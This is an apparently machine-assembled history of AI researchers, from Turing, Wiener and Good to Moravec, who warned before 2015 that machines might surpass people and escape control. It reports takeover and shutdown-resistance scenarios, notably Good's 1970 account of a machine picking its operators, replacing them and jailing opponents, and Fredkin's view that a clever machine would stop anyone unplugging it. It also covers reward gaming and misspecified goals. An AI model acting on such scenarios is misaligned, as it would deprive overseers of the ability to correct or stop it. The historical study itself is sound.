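# AI researchers who took the risks of advanced AI seriously before 2015

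## What was the tool view of AI, and what counted as breaking with it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the 1950s, with the aim of building machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or understanding speech. For the next sixty years, most AI researchers held the tool view, the belief that AI systems, however clever, are and will remain instruments that do what their users and programmers direct.

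A minority of AI researchers disagreed. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. All five held that machines could come to pursue their own goals, surpass people and escape human control. They agreed on little else, and some of them looked forward to that outcome. The period ends in January 2015, when many of the best-known AI researchers signed an open letter on keeping the technology safe and beneficial, and the worry became much easier to voice.

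### How researchers stated the tool view

Arthur Samuel had written one of the first programs that could learn, a checkers player that improved with practice. In *Science* on 16 September 1960, he replied to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that learning machines might escape their makers' control. A machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", Samuel wrote in the reply's central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also wrote. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

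Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, looked back at a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s and remarked that Wiener had wrongly thought some tasks impossible for computers and had not foreseen how fast, cheap and reliable they would become. But Samuel still considered Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

The clearest version of the view dates from 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had reported feeling an "alien intelligence" across the board. In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, a paper for a workshop of AI researchers, Ford and Hayes (1997) agreed with him and thought it good news. They argued that people make tools to do what they cannot do unaided, so a useful tool has to be alien in some way. Deep Blue extends the mind as a steam shovel extends the muscles. They suggested that the match could even be described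 as Kasparov against a man who knew rather little chess and had a very good chess tool. In their view, Deep Blue had no agenda: "All it does is figure out a good move from a chess position." They put it in the same category as a scientific calculator.

Ford and Hayes also used HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain how a machine might go wrong. They argued that HAL broke down because its makers had given it human-like emotions and a social role and then made it lie to its friends. Their remedy was to stop making machines that imitate people.

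The tool view in its serious form is about whose purposes a machine serves, and it leaves open how clever the machine is. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) described a popular belief that computers merely imitate thought, because their designers made them to obey simple commands. Ford and Hayes rejected that belief and wrote that their tools "really do think, in many ways better than we can". Hayes kept to the tool view. Alexander Kruel, a blogger who questioned AI researchers about risk between 2011 and 2013, asked him for the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous," according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

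The field's daily work made the tool view easy to hold. Early researchers had wanted programs with a person's general problem-solving ability, but Nilsson (1995) recounted in *Eye on the Prize* that the emphasis moved to "performance programs" that were good at one narrow thing. Researchers who spent their careers on such programs had little reason to ask whether a program might have goals of its own. Nilsson expected the field to turn back towards general programs, which would use the narrow ones as tools "much like humans do". The tools' user would then also be a program, which is roughly where the tool view runs into difficulty.

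The tool view had never been unanimous. Bolter (1984), in *Daedalus*, recalled that AI specialists of the 1960s, then misfits in the world of computing, had talked of replacing the human mind and creating a new species for the planet. The talk was more modest by the time Kruel sent out his questions. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, the AI researcher Paul Cohen said that the next few decades would go into "assistants, amplifiers, and parts of the scientific/creative process", and that there was little reason to think anyone wanted complete, autonomous machine scientists. Kruel's own impression, which was not a count, was that most researchers cared more about tools such as data-mining software than about autonomous AI. The view also outlived the period. Rus (2017), speaking as head of MIT's AI laboratory in *Remarks on AI*, still began from the premise that "AI is just a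 tool".

### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about dangerous AI tend to combine three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The surpassing claim is that machines will eventually surpass people at intellectual work in general. The autonomy claim is that such machines will act on their own goals. The catastrophe claim is that the result may be disastrous for humanity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly every such task. An intelligence explosion would lead from AGI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual tasks can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still. This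 argument supports fast growth only if each round of improvement is about as easy as the one before, or easier, and some people who accepted the surpassing claim doubted that.

The catastrophe claim was usually about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or pandemic that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

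Many researchers accepted one claim but not the others. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) includes a survey in which AI scientists expected human-level machines this century and superintelligence within a few decades after that. Yet they gave the highest average probability, 40%, to an outcome that was "on balance good". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, disputed the link between the surpassing and autonomy claims. In a passage included in the University of Washington CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the popular nightmare "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought a machine was no more likely to start doing things for its own purposes than a calculator was to start making its own calculations.

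One can also expect serious harm from AI and still hold the tool view, since people can misuse a tool or rely too much on one that does exactly what they ask. An anonymous expert in Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) thought the biggest risk was that people would grow so dependent on AI that they lost their own cognitive abilities, as drivers with GPS were losing the ability to read maps.

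People therefore break with the tool view when they accept the autonomy claim, whether or not it frightens them. If they accept only the surpassing claim, they still expect tools, just very powerful ones.

### What "goals of its own" can mean

The phrase has two readings, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer had in mind. On the strong reading, a machine comes up with a purpose that nobody gave it. On the weak reading, it pursues an objective that people gave it, but by means or to lengths that they never intended.

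Samuel's argument applies mainly to the strong reading, and even there it had opponents. Creative Computing (1977) quoted a well-known AI researcher who said the maxim that computers do only what they are programmed to do is "indubitably true, and supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". He argued that humans also think and create because of a program, supplied by biology and later modified. Samuel had presented this idea as absurd, but the researchers who broke with the tool view mostly accepted it without embarrassment.

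The weak reading needs no such philosophy. Samuel half granted it when he allowed machines "subsidiary intentions", and the mathematics of the field shows how much that concession can carry. An agent, in AI, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it. If $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $U(o)$ is that outcome's number, then an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

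$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one. The robot delivers the parcel 90% of the time if it takes the path and 99% of the time if it takes a short cut across a flowerbed. The expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.99, so it takes the short cut. It tramples the flowers only because the function leaves them out. If the designers subtract 0.5 for trampled flowers, the short cut's expected utility falls to 0.49 and the robot keeps to the path, but it could still damage other things they forgot to include.

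Reinforcement learning is a way to get such behaviour without writing out every rule. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it over time. Designers often have it maximise a sum such as $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A utility function ranks states of the world, whereas reward is a signal the agent receives. This difference mattered later because an agent might find ways to raise the signal without doing the task.

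In this sense, Deep Blue was close to being an agent. It too scored possible positions and chose the move that led to the best one it could find. It was safe because it could only make chess moves and modeled only a chessboard. Ford and Hayes were right about Deep Blue, but their reason, that it lacked an agenda, applies only to machines with objectives and actions that narrow. A machine that used the same method with a wider range of actions and a richer model of the world could do something terrible that its designers didn't expect, even without human vanity or resentment.

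Some researchers understood the weak reading and were not alarmed by it. William Uther, another of Kruel's respondents, expected AI's problems to be "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", which he found less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. Much of the case for the autonomy claim before 2015 also rested on the idea that very capable machines would maximise a utility function, which is open to doubt. Burden et al. (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that this was an assumption, since people do not obviously maximise any utility function and so general intelligence does not require it.

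### Who broke with it, and who counts as mainstream

The people in this history mostly accepted the surpassing and autonomy claims but disagreed about what should follow. Moravec welcomed succession, the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence. Schmidhuber's view was the closest to his. He told Kruel that all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", and that the survivors of competition among machines would determine in hindsight which values were good. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared succession and warned against it. Omohundro, Legg and Russell treated safety as an engineering problem to work on with the field's own methods before such machines arrived. These groupings are rough, since Legg also ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, and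 Hugo de Garis, who worked on hardware for artificial brains, wanted to build godlike machines while expecting a terrible war over whether to build them.

"Mainstream" here describes a researcher's career, not the popularity of their opinions. A mainstream researcher held a research post, published peer-reviewed work, and had technical results that colleagues recognised even if they disagreed with the forecasts. The test matters because a standard reply to warnings about AI was that they came from people who did not know the subject. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), for example, Rodney Brooks complained of alarm from people "who are in tech but not AI".

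That reply does not work against Schmidhuber, who helped to invent one of the most widely used neural networks. American Scientist's *Jurgen Schmidhuber* lists him as a professor in Munich and co-director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Legg took his doctorate at IDSIA and held a post at University College London's Gatsby Unit before he helped to found DeepMind, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon and Russell at Berkeley. Omohundro is a less clear case, since he had been a professor at the University of Illinois but wrote about AI's dangers from his own small company. Credentials did not guarantee a sympathetic hearing, though. Legg told TIME that many people found it "completely bonkers" when he talked about how soon AGI might come and what it might do.

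Three people in this history were on the border of the AI field. Joy was a systems engineer known for his work on the Unix operating system. Douglas Hofstadter was a cognitive scientist who wrote programs to model how people make analogies. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who developed reading machines for the blind and made many confident predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for similar conclusions from outside the field.

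The main dates, for orientation:

- 1951: Alan Turing's lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"
- 1960: Wiener's warning in *Science* and Samuel's reply
- 1965: Good's paper on the intelligence explosion
- 1988: Moravec's book *Mind Children*
- 1997: Warwick's book *March of the Machines*
- 2000: Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"; public meetings at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon; Marcus Hutter's first paper on universal AI, the theory of an ideal agent that learns in any computable environment
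- 2003: Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself
- 2005: de Garis's book *The Artilect War*
- 2008: Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives"; Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*
- 2008–2009: a panel on long-term AI futures at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)
- 2010: the founding of DeepMind
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*; a newspaper article on AI risk by Stephen Hawking, Russell and two physicists
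- January 2015: a conference in Puerto Rico and the open letter on safe and beneficial AI

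## Which founders of computing and AI warned about intelligent machines before 1988?

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the computer before anyone built one, gave a talk on BBC radio called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He said that once machines could think at all, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

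Turing mentioned the obvious remedy, switching the machines off, in another statement from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Even if people could keep machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", Turing said, they ought to "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He offered no other safeguard. He also gave little reason why a machine that thinks better than people should end up in charge of them, so his warning is more a forecast than an argument. In his best-known paper, from 1950, he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, as Burden et al. point out, but he thought conjectures were useful as long as nobody mistook them for facts.

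### Wiener on speed and purposes

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a warning that applies even if a machine has no desires and is no smarter than its owner. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

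His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which Samuel himself had written. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors that Samuel had chosen, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and went over past games to find the weights that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat Samuel.

Wiener granted that people could probably understand any such machine eventually, but he worried that they would do so too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch only helps someone who learns in time that he should press it.

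Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also expected armies to use war games to train machines for nuclear war, since nobody could supply enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that where people cannot interfere in time, they need to be certain that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell later built much of his own case on this sentence.

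The danger arises only when both failures occur. An owner who can see the bottles piling up will easily correct a bad instruction, and a fast machine with the right instruction does no harm.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This argument is weaker, because a clever Greek slave in a Roman household had interests of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have its own interests. Samuel's reply that machines have no will fairly answers the slave comparison, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do.

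As a remedy, Wiener asked people to use their imagination fully before putting new powers to work, and he denied that faster was always better. He gave no method for checking that a purpose was the right one, but he expected the work to be hard. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

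### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, took the subject further than anyone else of his generation. In a 1959 report, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early warnings, Good wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might bring Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

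In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building the equivalent of a baby's brain would be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, not altogether seriously, the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge.

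The famous version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, with the unstated one included, the argument is:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
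4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the gains stay large and come quickly.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first such machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
7. So it is the last invention that people need ever make.

Step 4 is the weakest, and Good never stated it. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor adds 0.5, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, as steps 1 to 3 require, but none reaches 2.

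Good did offer some evidence that extra ability would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains in the usual way. James Barrat quotes Good's reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good said that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. This supports step 1 but has no bearing on how the tenth machine compares with the ninth.

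In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought this unlikely, but in a note he allowed that a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, as firms and countries do. One of the volume's editors was more doubtful, and thought some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the general objection is still reasonable because progress may depend on things that a cleverer designer cannot supply, such as the results of slow experiments.

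Step 6 has a different problem, which is that it is close to circular. People would have to trust the machine before it told them how to make it trustworthy, and a machine that was not docile could give them false instructions. The explosion does not depend on this step, but human safety does. Good gave it only one clause, and most of his paper is about how the brain might work. In his opening sentence, he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. (Hans Moravec's 1988 book gave a related reason for pressing ahead.) In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits.

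That is fair to the 1965 paper, but by 1970 Good had thought about the off switch and decided that it would probably fail. Muehlhauser's timeline gives his reasons at length. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents mocked, and jailed if necessary. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians. He also called for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

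In 1982 Good sketched a machine that would study many examples of behaviour people called ethical and work out a general theory from them. He also thought it possible that people would have to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems, which raises the difficulty with step 6 again. His last comment on the subject came in a short biography he wrote for an award in 1998, which Barrat found among his papers. In it, he suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

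### Fredkin, Minsky and Solomonoff

In the 1970s, Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, was worried about competition. He told Pamela McCorduck, for her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, that artificial intelligences with "independent goals" would eventually come whatever anyone did. He said people could hardly expect to keep something a million times smarter than themselves as a slave. He thought the change would take hours once it began, so if it happened at Stanford, the university's AI laboratory might suddenly hold immense power.

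Fredkin rejected most of the proposed remedies. He thought a very clever machine would prevent anyone from unplugging it. John McCarthy, who had named the field, had suggested asking an AI what to do, but Fredkin objected that this assumed well-meaning people would have one first. Fredkin believed that Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic, wanted to stop research, which he considered impossible because computers were becoming so cheap that a lone genius could do the work in private. Fredkin therefore wanted research to continue in the way most likely to benefit society, partly because only another AI could detect what the lone genius was doing. This is much the same dilemma as Good's, because protecting against dangerous machines requires building one.

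Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, returned to Wiener's problem. In an afterword to Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and would instead state their intentions to programs that wrote the code. He saw three risks in this. The first was that the more freedom a program had in choosing its methods, the more likely it was to misread the goal, and the user to notice too late. The second was that users would deceive themselves about what they wanted. People like to believe that they have clear wishes and merely struggle to express them, but Minsky thought that minds do not contain pure wishes. His concern goes deeper than that of Wiener, who had written as if people had a purpose "we really desire" and the difficulty lay in conveying it.

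Minsky thought the "ultimate risk" came from programs designed to achieve goals and to make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build such programs to avoid having to work out what they themselves wanted. Once the machines were built, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of human ones. He illustrated this with science fiction and did not propose a safeguard.

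Ray Solomonoff feared the speed of change. He had been one of the ten or so people at the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that launched AI, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, and he stayed for the whole summer. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he put something like Good's step 4 into equations. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let $R$ be the rate of spending on artificial researchers, where $R = 1$ would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. Then

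$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Money buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at about 0.173, so that a community of fixed size would double $x$ every four years, roughly the rate at the time. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because of the squared term, $c$ reaches infinity in a finite time, about 11 years for $R = 0.1$ and about 21 years for $R = 0.01$, so cutting the budget by nine-tenths nearly doubles the wait. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations no longer apply, so he predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. By his cost estimates, the process could start about forty years later, around 2025.

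The result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling of $x$ takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the second equation would become $d \ln x / dt = Ac/x$. With $R = 0.1$, the community would then be a little under four times its starting size after 11 years. Nobody in 1985 had the data to show which version was closer to the truth.

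Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and computers all arriving in a single year. To help people cope, he suggested that the machines explain each new technology to them, since they would be foolish to use any they could not understand. He also suggested that the machines predict the results of social policies. Because publishing a prediction can change what happens, someone would have to give the predictor "ethical guidelines" or decide which predictions to publish. He fully accepted that machines would surpass people, but he still saw them more or less as tools and did not discuss machines with goals of their own.

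### How colleagues reacted, and whether research followed

The most direct account of what colleagues thought comes from Fredkin, who told McCorduck that they got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some agreed with him but thought it "a great disservice to the world" to mention it, and others told him to wait until AI was more obviously on its way. This is only Fredkin's account, and he was frustrated. He exaggerated when he said that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry; in the same chapter of McCorduck's book, Minsky says that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI will be "a huge disaster some day".

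Another often-quoted prediction is much less reliable as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months later. In a study of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this, and that the article contained plain errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald".

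The warnings led to no research programme on controlling intelligent machines before 1988. Researchers had the chance to take up Good's ideas. He had presented them at two conferences, including the AI sessions of an electrical engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to a note of his quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Nobody had founded the association he had proposed by 1980, and the first article to cite his 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence seems to date from 2012. Solomonoff's mathematics of induction became a foundation of universal AI, but this work was separate from his worries about society.

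The warnings were neglected partly because human-level machines seemed far off. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 42% expected such machines to take more than fifty years, and after about 1973 few experts discussed them as a medium-term prospect. Still, a majority of the respondents expected them within fifty years, which is soon enough to justify some preparation. It probably mattered as much that the warnings gave researchers so little to do. Wiener told people to be sure of their purposes, and Good told them to keep an eye on motivation, but in 1970 nobody had a machine on which to try either piece of advice.

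Even the fact that these people had worried was largely forgotten. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007, people who raised the subject were usually told to come back when anyone "besides random Internet crackpots" believed it.

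## Why did Hans Moravec expect robots to displace people?

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998) that machines would take humanity's place, and he was in favour of it. In both books he forecast when computers would have the power to match a human brain, and he argued that people could not compete with the machines that came next.

Moravec's interest in computing power began with the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. A mainframe computer steered it by radio. As a graduate student in the 1970s, Moravec wrote a program that picked out a few dozen corners of objects in the camera's view and compared pictures from different positions to work out how far away each corner was. The program then planned a path, moved the Cart about a metre and began again. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview by Charles Platt, Moravec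 recalled that by 1979 the Cart reached its destination three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, wrote that early AI programs did logic and calculus about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He thought evolution explained the gap. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. The skills that feel effortless therefore need the most computing.

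### How much computing power is a brain worth?

This view was unusual in AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy jokingly put the number at two Newtons and three Einsteins. But simple vision programs already overwhelmed the laboratory's mainframe, which ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), so Moravec tried to estimate how much computing power a whole brain would need.

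The best-known version is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He started with the retina, because scientists understand it well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

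$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of it does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, the brain's computing power is $1{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 10^8$, or 100 million MIPS.

The second step is imprecise. Moravec gave the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain's volume would be 30,000 times greater. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he used mass instead and counted only the retina's processing circuitry, which he put at 0.02 gram. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, and he again rounded the answer to 100 million MIPS.

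Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

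To get a date, Moravec needed a price. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Personal computers of the late 1990s managed about 100 MIPS. If computing power at a given price doubles every $d$ years, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{10^8}{10^2} \approx 20d \text{ years}$$

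Moravec found that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998, those rates give 2038, 2028 and 2018 respectively. Moravec himself forecast the 2020s.

Moravec twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got a trillion operations per second, which he thought an effort like the Apollo programme could reach in about ten years. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. For *Robot* he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. The ten-year forecast was badly wrong, but his forecast in *Mind Children* was more accurate. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010,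 and in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintoshes into a supercomputer that powerful for about $6 million.

### Was computing power really the obstacle?

The journal published the 1998 paper with comments from readers and Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the brain's computing power could be estimated from the retina, because the retina is flat and highly specialised. He made his own estimate from the cortex. He reasoned that it has about $10^8$ columns of neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, which makes $10^{14}$ links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the brain would need $10^{16}$ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

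Sandberg also argued that Moravec should have counted neurons, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. That ratio would lower Moravec's estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg took it as a sign that the estimate was too low.

Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low. He objected to counting signals at all because he thought the result of a computation mattered, not "the fuss in doing it". Another reader suggested that structures inside neurons might do extra computing. Moravec answered that he had measured what a whole retina accomplishes, which already includes anything its cells do internally.

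The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, so if Sandberg was right, the machines would come only 7 to 13 years later. Ruling out human-level hardware in the twenty-first century required showing that Moravec was wrong by a factor of many thousands, or that prices would stop falling.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection to Moravec's claim that AI had stalled for thirty years because its computers got no faster. Moravec argued that computing prices fell, but the amount researchers spent per machine fell just as fast, so a typical AI program ran at 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990. As evidence, he cited chess, vision and speech recognition, which improved once they had faster machines. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a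 program knew. Moravec's evidence did not show that faster machines would help with those problems.

Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether the gathering of that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers vast computers, but he thought computing power determined the rate of progress "under current circumstances". This conceded part of Hanson's point, since Moravec's forecast was about future circumstances.

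Hanson also asked why, if hardware was all that mattered, the field should not fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tested this with a simple model. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget could achieve it in year 14, but he did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. His theory therefore required both computing power and a great many experiments, but he had an estimate only for the computing power.

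Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, have since settled much of this argument in Moravec's favour. Hanson was right that programs needed a great deal of knowledge, but computing power turned out to be how they acquired it. Moravec came close to predicting this in the 1998 paper, where he expected big computers at the factory to learn from large sets of examples and pass on the results to many cheaper machines.

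### How the forecast compares with the computers of 2025–2026

Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It can do about 105 trillion floating-point operations (simple arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. By this comparison, Moravec's forecast was almost exactly right.

The units differ, though. Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmark programs that mix many kinds of work, whereas a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. An ordinary desktop processor is closer to what he had in mind. A processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles per second and finishing four instructions per cycle, does 320,000 MIPS and is about 300 times too slow to match his estimate for a brain. The shortfall in memory is larger. Moravec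 thought a well-balanced computer needs about one megabyte per MIPS, or 100 terabytes for a brain, and the graphics card has 32 gigabytes.

His forecast for robots was less accurate than his forecast for chips. He expected engineers to repeat the evolution of the vertebrate brain at about ten million times the original speed. The table combines the computing power figures he gave in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) with the dates he gave Platt.

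| Generation | Computing power | Animal | New ability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does simple chores from fixed programs | 2010 |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from its successes and failures | 2020 |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world | 2030 |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons in the abstract | 2040 |

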